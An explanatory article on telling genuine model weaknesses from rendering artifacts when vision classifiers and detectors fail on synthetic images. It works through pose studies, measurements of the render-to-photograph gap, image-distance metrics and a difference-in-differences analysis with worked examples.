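# Telling real shortcuts from rendering artifacts when a vision model fails on synthetic images

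## What a failure on a rendered image can mean

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns a label for it, or the positions and labels of the objects in it. Photographs are a slow way to find the conditions under which such a model fails. Few of them show a school bus lying on its side, and two photographs of a bus rarely differ only in its orientation. Testers can avoid both problems by using renders, which are images that graphics software computes from a 3D model of a scene. With renders, a tester can turn the bus over while keeping the light, background and camera the same. Each property that the tester varies is a factor. A sweep is a series of renders in which one factor takes many values, and the baseline condition is the easy, ordinary setting of that factor, such as an upright object seen from the front. But a model that learned from photographs may fail on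 a render either because of the factor or because the image does not look enough like a photograph, and the tester cannot tell which from the score alone.

### The pose search of 2018

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) made the question pressing. It tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, on renders of 30 objects. These were the highest-quality models from about 100 purchased 3D models, and comprised 20 vehicles and 10 street-related items. On 36 ordinary views of each object, from 12 directions at three distances, the classifier was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet's own photographs. The next test used random poses, with any rotation and any position within the camera's view. It rendered a million poses under each of three lightings, all on a plain background in ImageNet's average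 colour. For the median object, the classifier labelled only 3.09% of the three million renders correctly, which is the source of the headline figure of 97% misclassified. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella, and the mean over all 30 objects works out at about 7%.

The fall from 83% to 3% reflects several changes at once. The ordinary views came from a different rendering program and had a white background. The random poses also placed many objects far from the camera, and the correct answers clustered at short distances. A further experiment by the same team isolates the effect of pose better because the renderer and background stayed the same. For each object, they took 100 poses that the classifier had already got right in the random search and resampled one coordinate at a time. A new pitch angle caused a misclassification 83% of the time (a median over objects),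 a new roll angle or depth 81%, a new yaw angle 69% and a sideways shift 42%. The smallest rotations that caused a misclassification were typically 8 to 10 degrees.

Other networks also failed on these poses. Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence and ran two more ImageNet classifiers on the renders. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs (MS COCO), failed on 75.5% of the poses of the 13 objects it could handle in ordinary views. AlexNet's figure is weak evidence that the failures transfer, since it also misclassified 99.67% of randomly chosen poses of the same objects. YOLOv3's results provide a better comparison, because it was right on 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and only 24.5% of those it had not. So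 some poses are hard for networks of quite different design. But all of these networks had learned from photographs and received the same renders, so we can't tell from their shared failures whether the pose was difficult or the image looked unfamiliar. The networks also usually gave different wrong labels, with only 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's matching Inception-v3's label.

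To show that such poses occur in the real world, the team collected 150 web photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five per object, and rendered the corresponding 3D model in the same pose. The classifier also got 98.3% of the renders wrong when the matching photograph looked unlike ImageNet's pictures, but it got about 45% right when the photograph looked like a normal ImageNet picture. The team also filmed a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella. The classifier recognised these objects in ordinary poses but misclassified them in some frames from odd angles.

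This is good evidence that odd poses also make the classifier fail on real photographs, but not of how often they do. The team picked photographs the classifier had failed on, so the result supports inferring a failed render from a failed photograph. A tester who starts with a failed render needs to infer whether a matching photograph would fail too. The 98.3% is also hard to interpret, because about 97% of randomly posed renders failed with no photograph to match. In the ordinary-looking group, the classifier's results on the photograph and its render differed nearly half the time. On a separate set of 56 matched pairs, its first choice was the same for both images in 71.4% of pairs, which is decent but leaves plenty of room for failures caused by the render.

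Later measurements suggest that failure rates on renders and photographs may differ a lot. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports accuracy drops of 14.5% to 45.5% across 38 networks on renders and an average drop of 5.2% on photographs, though the photographs may simply contain milder poses. Recent image encoders still have trouble with viewpoint changes. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), encoders such as DINOv3 outline objects less accurately as the viewpoint moves away from the reference views.

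### How a render comes to differ from a photograph

A renderer starts from meshes, which are surfaces built out of small triangles, along with texture images and settings for how the material reflects light. The user adds lights and a virtual camera, and the software computes the colour of every pixel. It can do so by rasterization, which projects the triangles onto the image and shades them by formula, or by ray tracing, which follows light through the scene. *Photorealistic Image Synthesis for Object Instance Detection* (Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues, 2019) explains that ray tracing produces reflection, refraction and the light that objects throw on one another as part of the calculation, while rasterization imitates each effect separately and leaves physically incorrect artifacts. Alcorn and colleagues used a rasterizer.

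*Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) divides the difference between synthetic and real images into an appearance gap (texture, colour, lighting, reflectance) and a content gap (the objects' types, number, positions, poses and sizes). A bus rendered alone on flat grey has both gaps, because it casts no shadow on a road, picks up no colour from objects around it, and is the only object in the image.

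The content gap can be the larger of the two. Hodaň and colleagues trained an object detector on synthetic images and tested it on photographs of 14 products on a warehouse shelf. Training on objects pasted over random photographs gave a precision score of 48.0. Ray-traced images of the objects in the wrong room gave 58.7, and ray-traced images on a model of the right shelf gave 71.9, so the surroundings account for 13 of the 24 points gained. With a different network inside the detector, ray tracing in the wrong room brought no gain, scoring 51.6 against 52.7 for the pasted objects. This experiment went from renders to photographs, the opposite of a sweep, but it shows that simulating light accurately may help little when the scene is wrong.

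A photograph has also passed through a camera. The lens bends straight lines, the sensor adds noise and records one colour per pixel, and the camera's processor fills in the missing colours and sets exposure and white balance. In *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) removed or added such steps one at a time and measured how much a network's performance differed between simulated and real images. In their indoor scene, where a small vehicle detects traffic cones, leaving out lens distortion hurt a detector trained on photographs the most, probably because it changed the shape of the cones. For street scenes, matching the real camera's white balance did more than any other camera step to bring the simulated images close to real ones. Noise had little effect, even at about five times the level in the real images. In both settings, a neural network that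 changed the look of the whole scene helped more than any camera step.

Adding noise and blur to renders is therefore a doubtful fix. *VALERIE22* (2023) reports a narrower gap after simulating the camera, but its simulation also adjusted exposure and was tuned to one set of street photographs. In *SynGallery* (2026), a study of painting recognition, every type of capture artifact added to the renders moved them further from real visitors' photographs in a current image encoder's representation space.

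A render that looks real to a person doesn't settle much either. Alcorn and colleagues found that most of their renders passed for photographs when shown alone, and they took this as a sign of quality. But networks can pick up differences that people miss. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) constructs a classifier whose error rate is at most 0.5% on AI-generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs but 99.25% on the photographs themselves, which is possible only if the network can tell the two kinds of image apart. The paper's images came from generative models, not a 3D engine, and the classifier was designed to fail on the photographs. Ordinarily trained networks that did better on the synthetic images also tended to do better on the real ones. Still, as Elmquist and colleagues argue, realism has to be judged by how the network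 under test responds.

### Five explanations of the same failure

Four accuracies describe the situation. Let P₀ and P₁ be the model's accuracy on photographs in the baseline condition and with the factor changed, and R₀ and R₁ the same for renders. The rendering gap is P₀ − R₀, provided the photographs and renders have comparable content. The factor effect is the drop within one kind of image, P₀ − P₁ or R₀ − R₁. Then

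R₁ = P₀ − (P₀ − R₀) − (P₀ − P₁) − [(R₀ − R₁) − (P₀ − P₁)].

The low score R₁ thus falls short of P₀ by the sum of the rendering gap, the factor's effect on photographs, and an interaction (the bracket), which is how much more the factor lowers the score on renders than on photographs. In the pose search, mean R₀ was about 83% and mean R₁ about 7%. Alcorn and colleagues never measured P₁, so we don't know how much of that 76-point drop is a real effect of pose and how much is an interaction.

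A failure can mean that the model relies on a **shortcut**. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. For diagnosis, it is more useful to define a shortcut narrowly, as reliance on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. The objects that usually appear near the target are a typical example of such a feature. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of current models on photographs of objects beside their usual neighbours (a skateboard with a person) and beside unusual ones (a skateboard with a cat). Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower with the unusual neighbours.

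**Fragility.** The loss is just as real here, but no misleading cue causes it. The model may have had few such views in training. Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training photographs of the relevant class and found nothing similar to their failed renders. The model's errors also varied widely, with a median of 240 different confident wrong labels per object, whereas one misleading cue should have produced only a handful. *OoD-Bench* (2021) draws a related distinction between diversity shift, in which the test data contain feature values absent from the training data, and correlation shift, in which the values are shared but their distribution differs. Fragility to rare poses corresponds to diversity shift, and reliance on a cue that has stopped predicting the label corresponds to correlation shift.

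**A constant rendering gap.** The model loses the same amount on every render, whatever the factor. Something like this appears across models in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), where all the models score lower on synthetic street scenes than on photographs and their ranking stays the same. A gap that is constant along a sweep lowers the whole curve, so it can explain a poor score but not a fall. It is a weak candidate for the pose search. When Alcorn and colleagues ran the same search on three footballs, which look much alike from every side, the classifier erred on only 4% to 5% of the renders. (A volleyball and a ping-pong ball did much worse, at 47% and 48%, though often with sensible confusions such as "golf ball".)

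The failure can reflect **an interaction** between the factor and the renderer, which may copy some values of the factor well and others badly. A purchased 3D model of a bus may have little detail on its underside, which shows only when the bus is overturned. Materials are a better documented case. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) notes that transparent and reflective surfaces break the assumption that rendered appearance is a reliable guide to an object's geometry. Hodaň and colleagues saw a similar dependence when they reduced the ray-tracing quality of their training images. Scores fell by about 6 points where scenes had daylight and varied materials, but did not fall on the shelf of matte cardboard boxes. The gap can also depend on the model and the kind of error. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026), the same model ranks first on real and synthetic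 images of road debris, yet false alarms rise on the synthetic ones and the failure profiles differ.

**Lost information.** Some views don't show enough to identify the object. A phone seen exactly edge-on, for example, is a thin dark bar. Alcorn and colleagues call classifying an object in an arbitrary pose "ill-posed", and lost information must account for some unknown share of their 97% failure rate. That share may be small, since people with unlimited time named 98.9% of the objects in unusual poses in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), though that study used different images.

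The explanations differ in what they predict for photographs and for the errors themselves:

| Explanation | Photographs in the baseline condition | Photographs with the factor changed | Pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Accuracy is high and close to that on renders | Accuracy falls about as far as on renders | Wrong labels follow the cue: the model names the class that usually goes with it |
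| Fragility | Accuracy is high and close to that on renders | Accuracy falls about as far as on renders | Errors increase as views become rarer in the training data; wrong labels scatter |
| Constant rendering gap | Accuracy is higher than on matching renders | Accuracy is higher than on renders by the same margin | Errors occur on renders at every value of the factor, baseline included |
| Interaction | Accuracy may match that on renders | Accuracy falls less than on renders, or occasionally more | Errors gather where the renderer is least faithful and move when its settings change |
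| Lost information | Accuracy is high and close to that on renders | Accuracy falls about as far as on renders | People fail on the same images; wrong labels are classes that look alike from that view |

Photographs in the baseline condition can reveal little beyond a constant gap. The tester needs photographs with the factor changed to detect an interaction. Accuracy scores can't distinguish a shortcut from fragility or lost information, because all three would produce the same accuracies, so the tester has to look at which errors the model makes. Real failures may combine several of the five, and then each row of the table describes only part of what the tester observes.

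### What to do about each

The remedy depends on the cause. A shortcut calls for training data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Fragility calls for more of the rare views, taken from many different objects. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained a network on failed poses, it learned the objects it had trained on but still failed on most poses of new ones. If the cause is a constant gap or an interaction, the fault is in the test and collecting such data wastes money. The tester should instead improve the renderer or adapt the model to renders before testing again. If information has been lost, neither new training data nor these fixes will help, and the designer has to supply a second view or let the system decline to answer.

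The opposite mistake, dismissing a real weakness as a rendering artifact, is more dangerous in a vehicle because the model may also fail to recognize a real overturned bus. But a repair that seems to work on synthetic images should be questioned as carefully as the original failure. Gairola and colleagues trained models on images with objects pasted beside others they rarely appear with. This reduced the performance drop on unusual pairings by up to 23.0 points on their synthetic benchmark, but by only up to 1.6 points on photographs. The benchmark includes pairings that never occur in the photographs, which may account for much of the difference, but the synthetic score alone would still have greatly overstated how much the training helped on photographs.

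## Measuring the gap between renders and photographs

A tester should measure the rendering gap, P₀ − R₀, before starting a sweep. If the model already misses half of the rendered upright buses in daylight, its failure on an overturned one is weak evidence that the pose caused it.

The tester first picks classes that the model knows and that have usable 3D models, and checks that each label means the same thing for renders and photographs. A photograph labeled "mug" may show a desk with a keyboard filling most of the frame, whereas a rendered mug usually stands alone. The tester then writes down the baseline condition, including pose, distance, light and background, before anyone sees a score. Otherwise, choosing views that the model happens to get right would raise R₀.

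The next step is to render many small variations within the baseline condition and collect photographs to compare with them. The best photographs show the same physical objects that the 3D models copy, in a matching setting. Using an existing dataset takes less work, but the tester has to discard photographs outside the baseline condition. Both sets of images should go through the same resizing, cropping and compression. The tester then reports the gap for each class with an uncertainty interval.

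### The 3DB baseline

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) automates the rendering half of this work with Blender, a free 3D graphics program. The user supplies object meshes and environments, then chooses the factors to vary, which the framework calls controls. Some controls change the scene before rendering, such as a rotation, and others alter the finished image, for example by adding noise. A search policy picks the combinations to render. The user then loads the model under test, and a dashboard displays its accuracy by object, environment and factor. An image with a complex background takes about 15 seconds to render, so the framework spreads the work over many machines.

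Before varying anything, *3DB* tested ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier, on renders of its 3D models in easy poses against a plain white background. The table compares the network's accuracy on those renders with its accuracy on ImageNet validation photographs of the same classes. The last column is photograph accuracy minus render accuracy, so a positive number means the network did worse on renders.

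| Class | Renders (%) | Photographs (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84.0 | +66.5 |
| Pitcher | 7.9 | 52.0 | +44.1 |
| Teapot | 47.8 | 80.0 | +32.2 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42.0 | +28.6 |
| Shoe | 59.2 | 82.0 | +22.8 |
| Hammer | 65.6 | 54.0 | −11.6 |
| Golf ball | 95.0 | 82.0 | −13.0 |
| Banana | 96.8 | 82.0 | −14.8 |
| Sandal | 88.0 | 66.0 | −22.0 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40.0 | −23.3 |
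| Lemon | 100.0 | 76.0 | −24.0 |
| Orange | 98.5 | 72.0 | −26.5 |
| Tennis ball | 100.0 | 68.0 | −32.0 |
| Baseball | 100.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| Power drill | 87.5 | 40.0 | −47.5 |
| Spatula | 76.1 | 18.0 | −58.1 |

The gap between renders and photographs averages 31 points across the 16 rows, ignoring its sign. Comparing mean accuracies hides most of this, because gaps in opposite directions cancel, leaving 69.8% on renders and 62.8% on photographs. Comparing the render mean with ResNet-18's accuracy on the whole ImageNet validation set, which is also 69.8%, would show no gap at all. The starting accuracy on renders also limits how large a drop a later sweep can measure. In a sweep that starts from the mug, accuracy can fall by only 13 points, so a factor with a strong effect will look mild, while the same factor could lower accuracy on the banana by up to 97 points.

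The network did better on renders than on photographs in 11 of the 16 rows, but the quality of the rendering probably explains little of this. The renders show a single object on white, which is easy to classify, while ImageNet's photographs include clutter, odd angles and several objects at once. Leclerc and colleagues also made sure that the network recognized their 3D models at a reasonable rate in simple views, which favours objects the network handles well.

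Four of the five objects with a positive gap are vessels. People tend to photograph bowls and mugs on tables and with something in them, and the white background removes that context, which may explain the gap. The team's later experiment with simulated drinks in the mug supports this explanation. But a badly rendered glaze or an unusual bowl could produce the same scores. Because the photographs and renders differ so much in content, the last column doesn't measure the effect of rendering alone.

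A gap measured on a white background may not hold on other backgrounds either. When the team put the objects in random poses on 20 other backgrounds, average accuracy on a grey pier was about a fifth of that in a factory yard. If a sweep uses an outdoor scene, the tester should measure the baseline in that scene too.

### Separating the object from the renderer

The table's two drills show how much the results depend on the particular object. Leclerc and colleagues list two toy power drills among their 3D models, and both rows have the same ImageNet accuracy, so they probably belong to ImageNet's one class of power drills. If so, with the same renderer, the same network's accuracy was 63.3% on one drill and 87.5% on the other. That 24-point difference is larger than the gap between renders and photographs for hammers, golf balls or bananas.

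With one 3D model per class, a low score may come from the renderer, from a poor scan, or from an object that the network would also fail to recognize in a photograph. The tester can't distinguish these causes by rendering the same mesh more times. The tester needs to both photograph and render several objects per class. Let pₖ and rₖ be the network's accuracy on photographs and renders of object k, for K objects. The estimated gap for the class is the mean of the differences pₖ − rₖ. Its standard error is s/√K, where s is the standard deviation of those differences. With K = 1, s is undefined, so the tester can give an interval for that object's gap but not for the class's.

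The two drills' scores on renders have a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the gap varies that much between objects, ten objects give a 95% interval of about ±12 points for the average gap, and thirty give about ±6. Two drills are little evidence for choosing the number of objects, so a small pilot would be wise.

Accuracy on photographs is also uncertain, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class. The banana's 82% is 41 correct answers. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 69% to 90%, which excludes the banana's 96.8% on renders. The hammer's interval of 40% to 67% includes its 65.6% on renders, so its gap may be due to chance.

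If every render has a matching photograph, it also helps to count the pairs in which the model is right on only one of the two. Suppose that in 100 pairs it is right only on the photograph 20 times and only on the render 20 times. The accuracy gap is zero, but the outcome differs in 40 of the pairs. You could not reliably infer from a failure on one of these renders that the model would also fail on the matching photograph.

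### Photographs and reconstructions of the same street

Scanning objects and photographing them again is slow, so another way to get matched pairs is to build the 3D scene from the photographs themselves. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network that learns from many photographs of a place what colour and density each point in space has, as seen from a given direction. The software computes each pixel of a new view by adding up these values along a line of sight. Gaussian splatting instead represents the scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs, which the software projects onto the image. Either method can recreate a photograph it wasn't trained on, with the same cars in the same places under the same light. This nearly eliminates the content gap, so the remaining difference comes mostly from rendering.

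In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) compared renders with photographs from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They fitted a NeRF-based renderer called NeuRAD to 111 daytime scenes, holding out the test photographs, and then rendered the held-out views. They ran four models trained on photographs on both versions: three object detectors and one model that maps lane markings and road edges. The scores below are mean average precision, which is higher when a model finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. Agreement measures how closely the detections on renders match those on photographs, with 100 for identical output.

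| Model | Photographs | Renders | Relative loss | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (detector) | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58.1% | 46.3 |
| PETR (detector) | 38.6 | 20.2 | 47.7% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer (detector) | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24.2% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 (road mapping) | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16.3% | 71.8 |
| MapTRv2, trained and tested in separate places | 26.6 | 23.2 | 12.8% | 67.1 |

PETR and BEVFormer scored almost the same on photographs, but PETR scored nearly nine points lower on renders. The gap therefore depends on the model as well as the renderer, so a figure measured with a different model is of limited use. The last two rows support reporting agreement as well as accuracy. When the mapping model was trained and tested in separate places, it lost a smaller share of its score, but its output on renders also agreed less with its output on photographs.

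The gap also depended on what was being rendered. Lindström and colleagues attribute the mapping model's smaller losses to NeuRAD's rendering static surroundings more accurately than moving objects. NeuRAD treats everything that moves as rigid, which suits cars better than pedestrians. Agreement also fell for all three detectors when the comparison included more distant objects. Part of that drop may reflect the detectors' ordinary unreliability at long range, but a tester who varied distance in these renders could mistake rendering blur for a weakness of the detector.

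These were favourable conditions for the renderer. The team excluded night scenes and heavy rain because no neural renderer for driving data could handle lens flare or water spray. The test views also lay between photographs that NeuRAD had used. A sweep has to leave the camera's original path, for example by moving into the next lane, where there is no photograph for comparison. When the team shifted the camera sideways by two metres, the score of a BEVFormer model already adapted to such renders fell from 32.3 to 26.9. They could not tell how much of the fall came from worse images and how much from a harder or rarer view. A baseline gap measured on the original path is therefore likely to understate the gap in the rest of the sweep.

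More recent renderers seem to have narrowed the gap, at least for path planning. *DecoupleGS* (2026) tested UniAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images, on real images and on renders of the same driving scenes. The average path error was 0.76 metres on real images and 0.82 metres on renders from the paper's own Gaussian-splatting simulator. Three rival simulators gave errors of 0.94 to 1.15 metres, which is 24% to 51% more than on real images. The simulator's developers ran the comparison themselves, so an independent repeat would be useful. The average path error can also stay steady while individual detections change.

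### Distances between sets of images

All these measurements need labelled photographs. Inferring the gap from how different the renders and photographs look would take less work, but it would conflate two gaps that Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. The perception gap is the divergence between simulated and real observations of the same state of the world. The performance gap is the absolute difference between how well a robot does in simulation and in reality. They note that a robot can move from simulation to reality without an exact copy of the world, provided its control policy is robust to the remaining differences.

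The usual measure of image difference is the Fréchet distance. A pretrained network, in most cases Inception-v3, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The tester computes the mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁ of the features for the photographs, and μ₂ and Σ₂ for the renders. If both sets of features follow normal distributions, the squared distance between them is

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

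where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the two averages lie, and the second how much the spreads differ. With a single feature the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². Published scores under the name FID (Fréchet inception distance) are values of d², and lower means closer.

The distance compares whole sets of images, so it also grows when the photographs show different things from the renders. *Habitat-GS* (2026) gives an example using a simpler measure, the cosine distance between average features from CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures. It compared indoor renders from Gaussian splatting and from ordinary meshes with two sets of photographs. The splatting renders were closer to both sets, at 0.155 against 0.256 for the team's own photographs and 0.252 against 0.343 for a public set. But switching from the team's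 photographs to the public set increased the distance about as much as switching from splatting to meshes.

Another test is to train a classifier to tell renders from photographs and measure its accuracy on new images. If a is the accuracy of the best possible classifier on equal numbers of photographs and renders of one class, then no vision model's accuracy on that class can differ between the two sets by more than 2a − 1. For example, if the best classifier were right 60% of the time, the gap could not exceed 20 points. But a trained classifier may fall short of the best one, so a score near 50% doesn't prove that the images are equivalent. A score near 100% is compatible with almost any gap, including none, because the classifier may have picked up on a harmless difference, such as file compression.

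The Fréchet distance between renders and photographs doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses on renders. Suppose a model chooses between two classes by whether a score w·x is positive, where x is the image's features, and rendering shifts every image's features by the same vector δ. The Fréchet distance computed on these features is exactly the length of δ, but the score changes by w·δ. If δ is at right angles to w, no prediction changes, however large the distance. If δ points against w, even a small shift changes the prediction for every image whose positive score was smaller than the drop. In practice, the distance is usually computed on a different network's features, so it is even less closely tied to the model's accuracy.

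Distances can still help to compare one method's renders for a single model. Lindström and colleagues found that FID and LPIPS tracked BEVFormer's agreement between renders and photographs well across driving sequences, and better than measures based on pixel values. LPIPS compares the network features of each render with those of its matching photograph. But FID gives only one value for a set of renders, so it can't show how models differ on that set. The three detectors' relative losses on the same renders ranged from 24% to 58%.

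The same team's rotation test shows that a large distance may not be the cause of a failure. When the team turned the cameras by 90 degrees, FID rose from 58 to 126 and the mapping model's score fell from 56.0 to 6.8. This model had already trained on some NeRF renders. After the team added rotated renders to its training, it scored 35.6 on the same rotated test images. The distance had not changed, so much of the original drop probably occurred because the model had rarely seen such views. The extra training may also have accustomed the model to poorer images, and the team stresses that the effects of unfamiliar views and poor image quality are hard to separate.

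### Whether photorealism closes the gap

People often confuse whether a model trained on renders will work on photographs with whether a model trained on photographs will respond normally to renders. Hodaň and colleagues' shelf experiment addressed the first question. A training image can be useful without looking real, as long as the model learns something from it that holds for photographs. A test image must meet a stricter standard, because the model has to respond to it as it would to a photograph. Success in training is therefore weak evidence that the same renders are suitable for testing.

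Researchers trained networks to estimate which way a car faces, using photographs combined with renders of three levels of quality. Error on new photographs fell when they replaced simple materials in the renders with complex ones, and fell again when they varied the direction and colour of the light. Realism therefore helped, though varying the light also made the training images more diverse. With 5,000 training images, the median error was 16 degrees for photographs alone, 14 degrees when a quarter or half of the images were renders, and 22 degrees for renders alone.

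In the reverse test, a network trained on one collection of street photographs had a median error of 2 degrees on new pictures from that collection. Its error rose to 13 degrees in a fully modelled industrial scene and to 27 degrees on renders of cars pasted over photographs. On photographs from a different collection, the error was 29.5 degrees, so the network had trouble with anything outside its own collection, real or rendered. A tester with a second set of photographs should run the model on it too. If performance drops as much there, synthetic appearance need not be the explanation.

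Poor rendering can make models trained on photographs fail. *VoLo*, a 2026 paper on robot manipulation, reports that several general-purpose vision tools worked on images from Isaac Sim, which uses path tracing (a form of ray tracing), but failed in simulators based on MuJoCo, whose images look much less real. In those images GroundingDINO, a detector that takes the name of an object as input, often found no mug, plate or basket, or boxed the wrong thing. Molmo2, which points at objects, tended to point at the middle of flat-shaded images. The paper attributes these failures to the renderer because they also appeared in other MuJoCo-based benchmarks. That is plausible, but the scenes and 3D models differed too, and the paper describes the failures without giving accuracy figures.

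Making simulated images more realistic sometimes has little effect on a model's scores. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. Replacing simulated backgrounds with real ones and adjusting the textures of important objects to match reality had only a limited effect on scores in the categories tested. Tasks that depended on colour or shape remained easier than those that depended on emotion, and the strongest of the three models stayed ahead. This supports the paper's comparisons between categories and models, but it doesn't show how the models would score with a real robot, because both versions were simulations.

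On this evidence, photorealism prevents wholesale failures like those in MuJoCo but doesn't close the gap. NeuRAD was the leading renderer for driving scenes when Lindström and colleagues used it, and it worked from photographs of the same streets, yet one detector lost more than half its score. Testers therefore have to measure the remaining gap for the model they are testing.

### Vision-language models

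Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have trained on far more varied pictures than an ImageNet classifier, probably including many renders. They still showed a gap between renders and photographs in the urban-perception benchmark described earlier.

The most recent evidence comes from *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models on 1,378 Blender renders of solar installations and vehicle repairs. The researchers work at Relantic, a company that builds tools for documenting physical work. Their renders closely imitate phone photographs, with simulated focus errors, hand shake, sensor noise and compression. One type of question asks for a fact about the scene, such as the distance shown on a tape measure or the characters on a number plate.

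For three of these questions the team also had real photographs, and models that did well on renders tended to do well on the photographs. The rank correlation across 22 models was at least 0.63 on each question, where 1 would mean an identical order. But rank correlation does not measure the size of the gap. If every model lost exactly 30 points on renders, the correlation would still be 1. The photographs also matched the renders only roughly. The rendered tape measures stand on roofs against solar modules, while the photographs show a tape against monitors, benches and a car battery. Any difference in scores would therefore reflect the change of content as well as the rendering gap, as in the 3DB table.

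The models also judged 75% of the upright tape measures in the renders to be leaning, which led them to reject many acceptable pictures. They may be poor at judging small angles, or something about the rendered tape may mislead them. As a baseline, a tester could photograph upright tapes from the same angles and ask the models the same question in the same words. If they call most of those tapes leaning too, the rendering is unlikely to be the cause.

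## Comparing drops in accuracy instead of scores

A tester can still learn from a sweep if the rendering gap stays the same throughout. Suppose a classifier recognizes 70% of rendered mugs that stand upright and 55% of the same mugs lying on their sides, and the synthetic look lowers both scores by c points. Without that effect, the scores would be 70 + c and 55 + c, and the drop would still be 15 points. The tester can therefore report the drop, R₀ − R₁, without knowing c.

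This calculation needs only renders, but it can't detect an interaction between position and rendering. If the mug's base is as poorly modelled as the underside of the purchased bus might be, part of the 15 points comes from the 3D model. The tester has to photograph mugs in both positions to measure that part.

### Four accuracies and one assumption

Suppose the tester takes those photographs and gets these invented results:

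| | Upright | On its side | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | P₀ = 92% | P₁ = 84% | 8 |
| Renders | R₀ = 70% | R₁ = 55% | 15 |
| Rendering gap (points) | 22 | 29 | |

The difference-in-differences is the drop on renders minus the drop on photographs:

D = (R₀ − R₁) − (P₀ − P₁).

D is the interaction from the first section's formula. Rearranging its terms gives D = (P₁ − R₁) − (P₀ − R₀), so D is the amount by which the rendering gap grows when the factor changes. Here both formulas give 7 points. If the gap does not depend on the factor, D is zero and the drop on renders equals the drop on photographs.

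Economists use the same arithmetic to estimate the effect of a policy. In the standard case described in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020), a policy applies to one group of people and not another. The estimate is the change in the first group's average outcome minus the change in the second's. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups' average outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Economists can't check this directly because they can't observe what would have happened without the policy. A tester of vision models can check the matching assumption, that accuracy drops by the same amount on photographs and renders, because P₁ can be measured by taking photographs.

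If measuring P₁ is impractical, the tester can assume that D is zero and predict P₁ as P₀ − (R₀ − R₁). In the example, this gives 77% instead of the true 84%, which would make laying the mug down seem nearly twice as harmful to accuracy as it is.

The factor also has to change in the same way in both kinds of image, which it may not have done in the 2022 study of unusual poses described earlier. D can also average zero because interactions cancel, for instance if the gap grows for glossy mugs and shrinks for matte ones. D is therefore worth computing separately for groups of objects that the renderer may handle differently.

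### Points or log-odds

The example has a further complication. Whether the factor hurts more on renders depends on how the tester measures the drop. If p is the accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The same four accuracies then give:

| | Upright | On its side | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.44 | ln(0.84/0.16) = 1.66 | 0.78 |
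| Renders | ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 | ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 | 0.65 |

Accuracy drops by 15 percentage points on renders and 8 on photographs, so D is +7 points. In log-odds, the drop is larger on photographs, and D changes sign to about −0.14.

The reversal happens because accuracy can't go above 100% or below 0%. A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If laying a mug down lowers every margin by the same amount, the only correct answers that become wrong are those whose margin was smaller than that amount. At 92% accuracy, most margins are probably large, so few answers change. At 70%, more images have small margins, so the same change lowers accuracy by more points. Close to 0%, few answers are correct to begin with, so the drop is small again.

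If the margins follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal), a uniform loss of margin is a uniform drop in log-odds. *Non-significant p-values?* illustrates this with lines that are evenly spaced in log-odds but unevenly spaced as probabilities. In the mug example, photographs fall from 92% to 84%, a drop of 0.78 in log-odds. The same drop would take renders from 70% to about 52%, or 18 points. They fell by only 15 points, so on this scale the factor hurt them less. But real margins may not follow a logistic distribution.

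The choice matters even more when the tester has no P₁ and has to predict it. Each row below uses the same three accuracies and assumes that a different quantity is equal for photographs and renders:

| Quantity assumed equal | Calculation | Predicted P₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of baseline accuracy retained | 92% × 55/70 | 72% |
| Drop in percentage points | 92% − 15 points | 77% |
| Drop in log-odds | 2.44 − 0.65 = 1.80 before rounding | 86% |
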